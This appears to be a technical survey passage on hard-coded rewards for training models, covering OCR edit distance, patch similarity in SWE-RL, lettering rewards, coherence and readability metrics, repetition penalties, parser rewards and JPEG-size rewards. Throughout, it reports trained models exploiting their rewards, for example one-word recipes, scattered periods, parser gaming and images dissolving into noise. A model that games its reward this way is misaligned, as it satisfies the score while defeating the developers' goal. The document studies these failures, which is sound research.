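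A model trained to lower edit distance should do well on tests that measure it, so other tests are more informative. The trained model improved on those too. On olmOCR-bench, which applies thousands of pass-or-fail checks to parsed pages, it scored 82.5, compared with 65.5 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL. On financial tables from FinTabNet, a score for structure and content rose from 82.6 to 95.9. Training with the edit-distance reward also held up better than SFT on colorful textbooks and slides, which were left out of the training data for that comparison.

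The reward depends on correct references, which take a lot of work to produce. Wang and colleagues generated some pages from templates, so they knew the correct text. For real pages, they had several models label the text and kept only the regions where the models agreed. If the models all made the same mistake, it became part of the reference, and edit distance penalizes the correct reading.

### Which cell is wrong

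Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) object in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that an edit distance is smooth but covers the whole page and doesn't show which table cell is wrong. Infinity-Parser's matching reduces this problem because its text term compares one segment at a time, but the model still receives a single number. The matching doesn't help within a table. If the three-digit figures for revenue and costs are swapped in a table on a 3,000-character page, a reader will get both wrong, but correcting them takes at most six edits, so the page still scores 0.998 or more.

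The tree distance that Song and colleagues used on their manuals suits tables better, because a table's markup nests cells inside rows. *DocPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit to the structure as 2 and a mismatch in a cell's content as 1. A missing instruction to stretch a heading over two columns therefore adds more to the distance than a misspelled heading, as it should, because everything under the heading may shift.

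Formulas have the opposite problem, because LaTeX, the usual notation, allows both `\frac{a}{b}` and `a \over b` for the same fraction. Turning one into the other takes 10 edits, and the longer string has 11 characters, so a correct answer in the other form scores only 0.09. The wrong fraction `\frac{a}{d}` scores 0.91. DocPO therefore bases 80% of the reward on a language model's judgment of whether the two formulas mean the same thing, and 20% on edit distance. Formulas that don't compile get zero. Because it relies on a model's judgment, the formula part of the reward is no longer hard-coded in the sense used here.

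DocPO trains a 3-billion-parameter model on cropped text blocks, tables and formulas. The comparison below covers OmniDocBench and DocElemHard, a harder set that the DocPO team built. The text score is an edit distance, so lower is better. Higher is better for tables and formulas, and the formula score compares how formulas look when printed.

| Element | Reward | OmniDocBench | DocElemHard |
|---|---|---|---|
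| Text | none | 0.0358 | 0.0910 |
| Text | string distance | 0.0238 | 0.0330 |
| Formulas | none | 92.61 | 86.69 |
| Formulas | string distance | 92.86 | 85.89 |
| Formulas | compile check, verdict and string distance | 93.93 | 87.69 |
| Tables | none | 89.30 | 83.20 |
| Tables | string distance | 90.05 | 86.01 |
| Tables | tree distance | 91.70 | 87.21 |

Using edit distance as the reward cut the error on difficult text by nearly two thirds. It barely helped with formulas, and the model got slightly worse on the harder formula set. The gains on tables were in between. These results are consistent with the view that edit distance works better when there are fewer ways to write a correct answer.

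### Nearly perfect outputs

As a model improves, its outputs for the same page all score close to 1. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward then barely distinguishes them, so they raise the reward to a power γ that grows from 1 toward 9 during training. When γ is 9, scores of 0.94 and 0.98 become 0.57 and 0.83.

GRPO cancels much of this stretching because it divides by the standard deviation. For scores of 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, the ordinary advantages are −1.52, −0.17, +0.51 and +1.18. After raising the scores to the ninth power, they are −1.43, −0.30, +0.43 and +1.30. The best output is reinforced somewhat more and the near misses less, but the order stays the same. When scores are extremely close to 1, the power barely changes the advantages because it multiplies every shortfall from 1 by about the same factor.

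The reported gains are larger than expected from this arithmetic. Text error on OmniDocBench fell from 0.0238 to 0.0125, and the table score rose from 91.70 to 93.01. With the exponent fixed at 2, 4 and 8, the table scores were 92.1, 91.9 and 92.3. These three scores show no steady trend, so it is hard to know how much of the further rise to 93.01 comes from the growing exponent rather than chance.

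Many pages give no training signal at any exponent. Rangapur and colleagues sampled eight transcriptions of each candidate page from their supervised model and found 6,096 pages on which the samples agreed. The model had already transcribed 4,713 of them correctly and did uniformly badly on 1,215. On the other 168, the reference was suspect. Leaving such pages out helped at first, but the advantage shrank during training, and Rangapur and colleagues kept the pages in the final run.

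### Pass-or-fail tests for pages

Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) dropped edit distance in *olmOCR 2*. They had a language model write web pages imitating real documents, so that a program can derive small tests from each page's source code, which contains the right answer. A test may require that a sentence appears, that one passage comes before another, that a formula looks right when rendered, or that a number stands below a particular heading. The reward is the share of a page's tests that the output passes, plus smaller rewards for stopping properly and for stating facts about the page such as its language.

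Tests of this kind do not penalize harmless differences. A caption that could reasonably come before or after a paragraph loses no reward in either place unless a test covers its position, whereas edit distance penalizes moving it. A number in the wrong column still fails its own test. Rangapur and colleagues describe a disadvantage: each test is pass-or-fail, so a nearly correct table can earn as little as a missing one. A page with many tests provides some gradation, because an output can pass, for example, five of eight.

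Comparisons between finished systems can't settle which reward is better. In the DocPO team's evaluation on cropped elements from OmniDocBench, DocPO scored 95.5, olmOCR 2 93.1 and Infinity-Parser 89.1, but the three had different training data and only DocPO had trained on crops. The results of olmOCR 2 on ParseBench, a test set of business documents, are better evidence of a reward's effect. It scored 0.84 for text content and 0.02 for formatting such as bold type and superscripts, probably in part because its reward contains no test for formatting.

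A test that only checks whether a sentence is present does not penalize an output for adding other text. The reward used to train OCRia-1, a 4-billion-parameter parser from Rangapur and colleagues, has 34 terms, including such tests, edit distance, tree distance for tables, and a check that chart values are under the right labels. Twelve of the terms are penalties, and several of the scores also pass through a filter for length and repetition.

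If a model transcribes a 3,000-character page perfectly and then repeats itself for another 3,000 characters, edit distance alone still gives it a reward of 0.5. OCRia-1's filter multiplies this by 0.84, because the output is nearly twice as long as it should be, and by 0.5, because half of it is repetition, which leaves 0.21. OCRia-1 also applies a separate penalty for excess length. Outputs that are too short lose part of their credit but incur no penalty, because a penalty could make half a page score lower than an empty answer.

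Combining so many terms causes problems. In GRPO, a term affects training only to the extent that its value varies among outputs for the same page, whatever its nominal weight. The edit-distance term for page content varied so little that it rarely determined which output ranked first. In one run the formatting term dominated training within ten steps, and table scores fell. Rescaling every term to vary equally was worse, because the penalties then counted as much as the scores they were supposed to protect, and the model stopped writing formatting marks, which could incur penalties. The finished system ranks first in all four ParseBench categories that the team tested, with a tie on plain text, but Rangapur and colleagues attribute most of this to their training data and don't isolate the effect of the reward.

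### Patches to software

In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B to fix bugs, using a reward based on the string distance between the model's patch and the one the developers accepted. A program has many correct forms, so running the project's tests would be a better check, but that requires a working installation of every project at the right version. By contrast, the history of public software projects provides millions of bug reports with accepted patches, and comparing two patches takes a fraction of a second.

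The model reads the report and the relevant files, reasons about the problem, and writes its changes. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Any other answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, which a standard Python routine calculates by comparing the model's patch with the accepted one. The routine's measure is closely related to Levenshtein distance. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search on either side of that run until nothing more matches. The similarity is twice the number of matched characters divided by the combined length of the two texts.

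Suppose the developers fixed a bug by changing a condition to "if x >= 0:", where x is an ordinary number. A model that writes "if not x < 0:" has also fixed it. The two lines have 8 matching characters and a combined length of 23, so the score is 2 × 8/23, or 0.70. The incorrect "if x > 1:" scores 16/19, or 0.84. In a real patch, the surrounding lines raise both scores, but the incorrect answer still scores higher. A patch that repairs the fault in another file would score even lower than "if not x < 0:". Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may discourage the model from exploring other valid solutions.

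The trained model nonetheless solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests on which patches are judged by running the project's tests. It did so by generating hundreds of candidate patches for each problem and choosing among them. When the model was told which files to edit and had one attempt per problem, it solved 34.8% after training on similarity, 29.6% after SFT, and 29.0% after training that rewarded only exact copies of the accepted patch. Exact matches are so rare for long patches that most groups would contain none.

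SWE-bench doesn't score a patch's wording, so this result is good evidence that a crude textual reward can improve something it doesn't measure. Across many thousands of bugs, patches that resemble the accepted one presumably touch the right function and make the right kind of change more often than patches that don't. Once a model usually does both, rewarding similarity helps little, but the reward still favors the developers' own wording.

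### Lettering in images

Image generators have long had trouble with spelling. Edit distance compares strings, so the reward first runs an optical character recognition (OCR) model, a trained network that finds text in an image and returns it as characters. The OCR model is frozen and was not trained on human preferences, so this reward, like FID, is a fixed score that relies on a network.

The best-studied example comes from Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that adapts GRPO to image generators. These start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. Flow-GRPO adds a little fresh noise at each step, so that every step has a definite probability that training can raise or lower. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, analyzed the version that its developers had trained on lettering, including the reward in the released code:

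reward = 1 − min(D, L) / L

Here L is the length of the requested text and D is its edit distance from the reader's output. The code removes spaces and ignores capitalization before comparing the two. If the requested text occurs anywhere in the output, D is zero, whatever else the picture contains.

One of the test prompts asks for "Unlock Secrets", which has 13 letters. A picture reading "Unlock Secrts" gets 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. If the word "today" also appears after the misspelling, the distance rises to 6 and the reward drops to 0.54. But "Unlock Secrets today" gets the full 1, and so does a picture covered in copies of the phrase. Extra text therefore lowers the reward only when the phrase is misspelled. This exemption is sensible because a street scene may well contain other signs, but it means the reward does not discourage stray lettering when the phrase is spelled correctly.

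Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures for each of 200 prompts not in the training data. Training raised the average reward from 0.54 to 0.92 and the share of pictures with a perfect reward from 0.19 to 0.64. These figures imply that pictures without a perfect reward averaged about 0.43 before training and 0.78 after it, so even the failures became mostly legible. Despite the average of 0.92, more than a third of the pictures still contained a mistake after training.

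| Length of text | Prompts | Perfect pictures before | Perfect pictures after | Prompts solved at least once in 32 tries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 characters | 80 | 28% | 73% | 85% | 96% |
| 14 to 16 | 58 | 16% | 65% | 79% | 100% |
| 17 or more | 62 | 10% | 51% | 71% | 97% |
| All | 200 | 19% | 64% | 79% | 97% |

The last two columns help to show whether the model became more reliable at something it could already do occasionally or learned to do something new. Most of the gain was in reliability, with 84% of it on texts that the original model had rendered correctly at least once in 32 attempts. A user could have got much the same benefit by generating 12 pictures with the original model and letting the reader pick the best. But the original model had failed all 32 attempts on 42 texts, and the trained model rendered 37 of these correctly at least once. "Unlock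 Secrets" went from 0 successes to 28. Across the 42 texts, the trained model's success rate was still only 35%.

Neither model ever correctly rendered certain strings, including "subsequently", "Sea Rover" and "E=mc²". The failure on "E=mc²" may be partly due to the reader: if it returns an ordinary 2 for the raised one, even a flawless picture scores only 0.8. Errors in the other direction are more worrying in training, because a generator could earn full marks for letter shapes that the reader accepts but people don't. Zhang and Liu used the same scoring rule to judge success and had no human raters, so their results can't rule this out. Checking the images with a different reader, kept out of training, would be an easy safeguard.

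A length penalty like the one in the film-quotation task could discourage stray text in images. In that task, Clay and colleagues reduced the reward for a success by the number of surplus tokens as a share of the maximum output length. They never let the reward fall below 0.5, so a rambling success still beat a failure. A penalty for lettering would need to make some allowance for text that belongs in the scene.

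A good picture also needs more than correct spelling. *POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained AnyText, a generator specialized in lettering, on three rewards at once: normalized edit distance, computed on the text a recognition model read from the picture; CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its description; and HPS, a reward model trained on human ratings of pictures. The rewards often ranked the pictures in a group differently, and in one inspection of 100 training samples, they conflicted on 50.

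Their method reinforces pictures that no other in the group matches or beats on all three rewards, discourages those that are worst by the same comparison, and ignores the rest, instead of judging every picture by the sum of its three scores. Training also moves from easy prompts to harder ones. The table gives results for English text.

| Training | Lines spelled exactly right | Edit similarity | CLIP | HPS |
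|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| Sum of the three rewards | 72.5% | 0.894 | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Selected pictures only | 73.8% | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Selected pictures, easy prompts first | 76.5% | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.269 |

Ordering the prompts improved spelling more than selecting the pictures did. Between the second row and the last, the share of faultless lines rose by four points, but the similarity score rose by only 0.005. Edit distance is typically insensitive to such improvements when scores are already near the maximum. Twenty-two people who compared pictures for 50 prompts preferred the final model to both the untrained one and the one trained on the sum, for both spelling and appearance. AnyText2, a newer generator without this training, spelled more lines correctly than the final model (81.2%) but scored lower on the other two measures.

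## Scoring the coherence of text without a reference

A story or an explanation, unlike a transcription, has no single right version to compare it with, so some developers score properties of the output itself, such as how often it repeats a phrase or how long its sentences are. Coherence is among the hardest of these properties to measure.

A text is coherent if its sentences connect, follow a sensible order, and deal with one subject. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use a jigsaw comparison from linguistics to distinguish cohesion from coherence. Cohesion is how well neighboring sentences fit together, like two pieces of the puzzle, and coherence is the picture that all the pieces make. Fluency is a property of single sentences, so ten well-written sentences from ten different newspapers are fluent but not coherent. A coherent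 text can still be false, like a well-told account of a flat Earth, or irrelevant, like an essay on tides when the prompt asked about taxes.

### One paragraph in three versions

The common measures are easiest to compare on a short example.

- Original: Anna bought an old boat. The boat had a hole in its hull. Anna patched the hole with tar. Then Anna sailed the boat to an island.
- Shuffled: Anna patched the hole with tar. The boat had a hole in its hull. Then Anna sailed the boat to an island. Anna bought an old boat.
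- Repeated: Anna patched the hole with tar, four times over.

**Repeated n-grams.** The simplest measure is the share of n-grams that are repeats, which is 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, computes this share for runs of three and subtracts it from the reward. The original has 25 three-word runs, all different, so its share is 0. The repeated version has 22 runs, of which six are distinct, so its share is 0.73. Shuffling creates no repeats here, so the shuffled version also gets a perfect 0, as would a list of random dictionary words.

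**Readability formulas.** The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The original has 27 words, 31 syllables and four sentences, so its grade is 0.6. The shuffled version has the same grade because the formula doesn't depend on order, and the repeated version gets 0.5. The easiest way to lower the grade is to add periods. Putting one after every word lowers the original's grade to −1.7.

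**The entity grid.** Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, track the people and things that a text mentions. Their grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell shows whether the entity is the subject (S), the object (O), in another role (X) or absent (–). This is the grid for the original:

| Sentence | Anna | boat | hole | hull | tar | island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
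| 1 | S | O | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | S | O | X | – | – |
| 3 | S | – | O | – | X | – |
| 4 | S | O | – | – | – | X |

Reading down the columns gives 18 steps from one sentence to the next. Two of them go from S to –, so that transition has a share of 0.11. The shares of all possible transitions describe the text, and a ranking algorithm learns to weight them from pairs of real articles and shuffled copies. A cruder score that needs no training is the share of steps in which an entity appears in both sentences. It is 3/18 for the original, 4/18 for the shuffled version and 1 for the repeated one. A generator could raise this score by starting every sentence with "Anna", regardless of what the rest of the sentence said.

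The grid also relies on software that recognizes when "she" and "Anna" refer to the same person. Barzilay and Lapata ran that software on each article before shuffling it, because its accuracy on shuffled text is close to random. A reward function would have to run it on the generator's text, even when that text is incoherent.

In 1998, Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer proposed measuring coherence by the similarity of adjacent sentences. Their method represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word occurs, and averages the word vectors in each sentence. The score is the average cosine between the vectors of adjacent sentences, where a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Newer systems get sentence vectors, or embeddings, from a neural network.

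The score can be roughly computed by hand if each content word gets its own dimension. The cosine between two sentences is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. The three neighboring pairs in the original score 0.29, 0.29 and 0.25, an average of 0.28. The shuffled version averages 0.36 because it puts the two sentences that share both "Anna" and "boat" side by side. Real embeddings would give different values, but identical sentences always get 1, the highest possible score.

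| Measure | Usually preferred | Original | Shuffled | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-word runs | low | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | low | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Entities carried over | high | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Adjacent similarity | high | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

None of the four ranks the original first without a tie. Developers also disagree on whether similarity between sentences is good. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes a model when sentences in its reasoning are too similar to earlier ones.

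**Perplexity.** A frozen language model can score a text by how well it predicts each token from the ones before. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, as in *Token Buncher* (2025). Unlike the other measures, perplexity evaluates each token given all the text before it, so shuffling a text usually raises its perplexity.

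Repetition lowers perplexity sharply. If one copy of the sentence about tar has a perplexity of 20, and the model gives each token in the next three copies a probability of 0.9, the four copies together have a perplexity of only 2.3. Among a handful of generated texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

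*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) corrects for this by squaring the share of distinct two-word runs and dividing the result by the logarithm of the perplexity. If both texts have a perplexity of 20, the original scores 0.31 and the repeated version 0.08, so the original correctly ranks higher.

### Scorers trained on scrambled text

Simple formulas can miss sentence order, so researchers trained networks to detect it. The training data is easy to make by scrambling the sentences of real texts. Such a network still counts as hard-coded if it stays frozen, because it wasn't trained on human preferences.

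*Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2018) tried this with recipes, where order matters and texts are usually short. Its scoring network adds up the word vectors in each sentence, which discards word order, and then reads the sentences in order. The network learned to make its representation of a recipe as different as possible from its representation of the same recipe with the sentences in reverse order. The reward is the output's similarity to the reference recipe minus its similarity to the reversed reference. It therefore still requires a reference, but it compares the sequence of steps instead of the wording.

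Bosselut and colleagues trained a generator on about 110,000 recipes, first with supervised learning and then with the self-critical method from image captioning. One version of the reward scored the whole recipe. Another scored passages of three to six sentences and gave each sentence its own reward. They computed BLEU on the words, on the sequence of cooking actions, and on the changes those actions cause, for example in temperature or shape.

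| Reward | Words | Actions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 4.74 | 4.83 | 26.35 |
| BLEU, single words | 5.60 | 5.09 | 25.43 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 5.42 | 4.99 | 26.35 |
| Order of whole recipe | 4.25 | 4.44 | 24.47 |
| Order of passages | 4.88 | 5.60 | 29.14 |
| Order of passages plus BLEU | 5.26 | 5.55 | 29.19 |

Rewarding the order of passages improved the actions and changes in recipes the most, while using a single score for the whole recipe did worse than using no reward. This suggests that much of the gain came from identifying which sentences were good.

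The human ratings are less clear. For 100 recipes, three judges each compared the last model in the table with the supervised one. The new reward was meant to improve the order of actions, and the judges preferred the last model's order in 45% of cases and the supervised model's in 38%, a gap that chance could produce with 300 judgments. Against the model trained on single-word BLEU, the result was 40% to 41%.

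The reward was also easy to hack. These models kept the supervised objective at a small weight, and without it a generator produced the one-word recipe "Here." for chili grits. Dropping the comparison with the reversed recipe similarly led to outputs such as "Serve." The scoring network was trained only on real recipes, so its scores for one-word recipes meant little. Even the better models reproduced common patterns without accounting for the particular dish. For example, one included a baking step for a strawberry pie that needed no baking, because most pies are baked.

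Cho and colleagues scored generated text without a reference. Their generator read the first five sentences of a hotel or business review and wrote the next five. A coherence scorer compared the two halves, and a cohesion scorer compared each sentence with the next. Both scorers learned to prefer real continuations to scrambled ones and to continuations from other reviews. The scrambled text had its sentences shuffled for the coherence scorer and its words shuffled for the cohesion scorer.

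The better coherence scorer ranked the real continuation of a TripAdvisor review above 100 false ones 26% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. It gave +0.37 to the real ending of a complaint about a dirty, overpriced hotel, and −0.20 to an ending that praised the clean rooms. It can therefore detect a sudden change of mood or subject.

In a test on 200 reviews, human judges found the reward-trained model more coherent than the supervised one in 37% of judgments and less coherent in 32%. On cohesion, the figures were 36% and 31%. Judges preferred human-written endings to the trained model's by 40% to 29% on coherence, but that result partly reflects who was counted, because Cho and colleagues had excluded judges who preferred the model to the human text more than 40% of the time.

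A scorer can be accurate on human text and still be a poor reward. In *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective*, Sun, Yang and Yousefzadeh (2020) trained a classifier to tell whether two passages came from the same Wikipedia paragraph. It was right 94% of the time, slightly more often than a person. They then used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, to stay on the subject of its prompt. Given a sentence about severe breathing problems, the trained model wrote a long passage that was full of medical words but made no sense, including the sentence "Stale bun cooking can make a fine meal."

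### Readability as a reward

Readability formulas have a clearer use in simplification, where the goal is to make a text easier without losing its content. An early system, *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), already rewarded fluency with a language model but measured simplicity by comparison with references. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, removed the references. They trained GPT-2 to rewrite news paragraphs and multiplied several scores between 0 and 1:

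- Simplicity: how close the drop in Flesch–Kincaid grade is to a target, times a similar score for replacing rare words with common ones. For a paragraph at grade 11, the target is a drop of 3.6 grades.
- Fluency: a language model's score, times the probability that a second network assigns to the text being human-written.
- Content: how well another network can fill in blanked-out words of the original after reading the simplified version.
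- Guardrails: 0 if the length falls outside 60% to 150% of the original's, or if the output names a person, place or organization that the original doesn't. Otherwise 1.

Because the parts are multiplied, a very high score on one can't make up for a zero on another. The targets and limits matter as much. The language model's score reaches its maximum when the output is as predictable as the original, so making the text more predictable through repetition doesn't raise the score further. The score falls to 0 when the perplexity is about 3.7 times the original's. Laban and colleagues worried that the generator would still exploit flaws in a fixed language model, for example by changing capital letters, so they kept retraining the second network on the generator's latest outputs. This part of the reward was therefore not fixed.

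Removing one part of the reward at a time showed what each part prevented. Without the fluency score, the model scattered periods through the text ("NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone"), much like the summaries from the model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L. Without the content score, it left out facts, including the name of Mars. Without the simplicity score, the rewritten text was sometimes harder to read than the original.

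The full model lowered the Flesch–Kincaid grade of every test paragraph, as expected from training on it. It improved Lexile, a readability score it hadn't trained on, for 72% of paragraphs, compared with 79% for professional rewrites. In a study with 244 usable submissions, people answered questions about news texts until they got them all right. They took 143 seconds on average with the model's versions and 174 with the originals, but the model's versions were 13% shorter. After an adjustment for length, people were 6% faster with the model's versions than with the originals, and 15% faster with the professional rewrites.

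More recently, *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to chat models, using GRPO to train them to answer patients' questions in plain language. The training set had 36,060 health questions and no reference answers. The reward subtracted points for the distance from a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6, for the share of words found in a medical dictionary, and for trivial answers. The paper tested whether the answers were still informative by having GPT-4o-mini use them to answer multiple-choice questions. The table compares the starting models, the same models with an instruction to write simply, and a version of GRPO that directs more of the reward to medical terms.

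| Model | Grade, advice questions | Accuracy, advice | Accuracy, facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.64 | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| with instruction | 5.23 | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| with training | 5.39 | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.89 | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| with instruction | 3.57 | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| with training | 5.29 | 75.5% | 76.3% |

Both trained models were less accurate than their starting versions. For Llama, training was the worse choice, because asking for plain language gave the same reading level without the loss of accuracy. Qwen, when asked for plain language, wrote more simply than the target, at a third- to fourth-grade level, and training kept it closer to the target and more accurate. Each percentage for advice has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The lost information was often items in a list. When asked about cholesterol drugs,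 for example, a trained model mentioned statins but merged the other classes into one vague sentence. The reward had no measure like Laban and colleagues' content score.

*Right at My Level* (2026) trains text simplifiers using GRPO with separate rewards for the share of words at or below a learner's level, for preserving the meaning, and for coherence. Few languages have the tools needed for such scoring. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a reference-free reward as ideal for a language with few reference simplifications, but no such metric exists for Catalan, so its reward still compares outputs with references.

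### Penalties for repetition

Repetition scores now usually serve as a penalty alongside a main reward in training. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), from Tencent, states that translation models tend to become repetitive late in reinforcement learning, which can make training collapse. Tencent therefore trains its translator with a reward that combines measures of translation quality with a repetition penalty.

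*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model whose main reward depended partly on the length of its reasoning, which led it to repeat itself on hard questions to make its reasoning longer. A penalty on repeated n-grams shortened the reasoning and improved the results. It worked best when applied only to the repeated tokens instead of to the whole output.

The penalty can also do harm. In *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, penalizing repeated three-token runs lowered accuracy by a further 5% to 9% on three mathematics tests. The paper suggests the penalty was too strong. Mathematical arguments have to restate the same expressions from line to line, so a short repeated run is a poor sign of a loop. It would be safer to penalize only longer runs, or only repetition above a threshold.

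A low repetition rate doesn't prove that a text is sound, either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories. When the model learned directly from its own judgments, its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and it began inserting strings of stray symbols into sentences. A repetition check would not detect these strings if each one were different.

### Grammar checked by a parser

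A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, gives a stricter test than a readability formula. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) used parsers to train language models in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, where human preference data are scarce. The model continued the first few words of a sentence in several ways, and a parser scored each continuation, with a small bonus for varied vocabulary. The model was then trained on pairs of continuations whose scores were far enough apart, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better output in a pair more probable relative to the worse one.

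The vocabulary bonus made up only a tenth of the Danish reward. Without it, 98.5% of outputs still contained a sentence that passed the parser's checks, compared with 99.5% with it, but the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia sentences rose from 19.8 to 32.5, a sign that training had damaged its general command of Danish.

For Icelandic, Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also checked outputs with a second parser that played no part in the reward.

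| Icelandic training | Passed by reward parser | Passed by second parser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| DPO with sampling at every step | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4% | 72.0% |

The paper concludes that the second and third methods gamed the reward. The evidence against GRPO is weak, because its one-point fall is only four outputs in 400. SAGA's second pass did about as badly on the second parser as the method the paper criticizes most. The researchers also used the second parser to decide when to stop, so it was not a fully independent test of the one-pass model.

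Native speakers, who took no part in those decisions, preferred SAGA's Icelandic to the starting model's in 80% of judgments, excluding ties. The figure was 69% in Danish and 52% in Norwegian, where the model was different. The Icelandic raters saw better fluency but almost no change in grammar, even though the reward was built on grammar. The outputs were too short to show whether the model had become more coherent over longer texts.

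### An impossible story with the same scores

A fixed rule can penalize loops, one-word sentences and broken grammar because they show in the wording of a text, but it may miss a contradiction. If "bought" is changed to "burned" in the first sentence of the example, giving "Anna burned an old boat", she goes on to patch and sail a boat that no longer exists. The repeated-run share, the reading grade, the entity grid and the hand-computed similarity don't change, because both verbs have one syllable and take the same subject and object.

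A strong language model might assign "patched" a lower probability after "burned", which would raise its perplexity a little. But perplexity also rises at a plot twist, a rare word or a surprising fact, so a generator trained to lower it learns to avoid these as well. The scorers trained on scrambled text have a different weakness, because their negative examples were reversed, shuffled or mismatched passages, not correctly ordered stories with one impossible event.

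The argument "All the ships in the harbor are insured, and this ship is insured, so it is in the harbor" is grammatical, easy to read and on one subject, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A scorer can't detect the error without working out what the sentences mean, which is a task for a human reader or a model trained to judge.

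## Scoring a single image without a reference

A picture, like a text, can look right in every small part and make no sense as a whole. Researchers have nevertheless developed many ways to score a picture without a reference image, and most of them don't use the prompt either.

### JPEG file size

The simplest such score is the size of the file after JPEG compression. JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds off the fine ones. A block of gravel therefore takes up much more space than a block of clear sky.

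*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used file size as a reward for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. File size was a convenient test of what a reward could add, because captions rarely mention it and so a user can't ask for it in a prompt. All images were 512 by 512 pixels, so only their content could change the file size.

Like the generators in the lettering experiments, Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture step by step, here in 50 steps. The probability of the finished picture is too hard to calculate, but each step draws from a bell curve around the network's prediction, so a program can calculate the probability of a single step exactly. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), the method that Black and colleagues developed, treats these steps as REINFORCE treats the tokens of a text:

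∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

Here c is the prompt, xₜ is the image with t steps left, x₀ is the finished image, and the sum is over all steps. Every step gets the same credit for the final reward, as every token does in GRPO. DDPO also normalizes each reward by subtracting a running mean of the rewards for the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation.

The prompts named 398 kinds of animal. When rewarded for small files, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed the animals. When rewarded for large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, and with further training the animals disappeared and only noise remained. For the pictures they displayed, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

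Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did without reinforcement learning. Pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient can pass from a score through the picture into the model's weights. Standard JPEG software blocks the gradient, partly because of the rounding. They therefore rewrote JPEG in a form that lets the gradient through, and they replaced file size with a related reward:

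r = −‖x − x′‖²

where x is the generated picture and x′ is the same picture after compression to a quarter of its size and decompression. A simple picture survives almost unchanged and scores near zero, the maximum. A busy one loses detail and scores lower.

The DRaFT method was over 200 times faster than DDPO at raising a learned aesthetic score. With the JPEG reward, it also produced pictures with plain backgrounds and smooth subjects. Reversing the sign of the reward filled the pictures with fine detail, and too much training on the reversed reward destroyed their content. In one example, an octopus has more than eight arms.

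These runs are good evidence that training can raise a fixed score, but not that it improves the pictures. DDPO succeeded at making files both smaller and larger, and at most one of those changes could have meant higher quality. The scores were accurate, since pictures of pure noise really are hard to compress. But a blank square would get the best small-file score for any prompt. The displayed pictures stayed recognizable because a person decided when to stop training.

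### How NIQE measures naturalness

NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, comes closer to measuring quality. It relies on the fact that, after a correction for local brightness and contrast, the pixel values of almost any undistorted photograph follow nearly the same bell curve. Blur, noise and compression change the curve's shape. *Quality Aware Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) and *Image Super-Resolution using Explicit Perceptual Loss* (2020) describe how to calculate NIQE.

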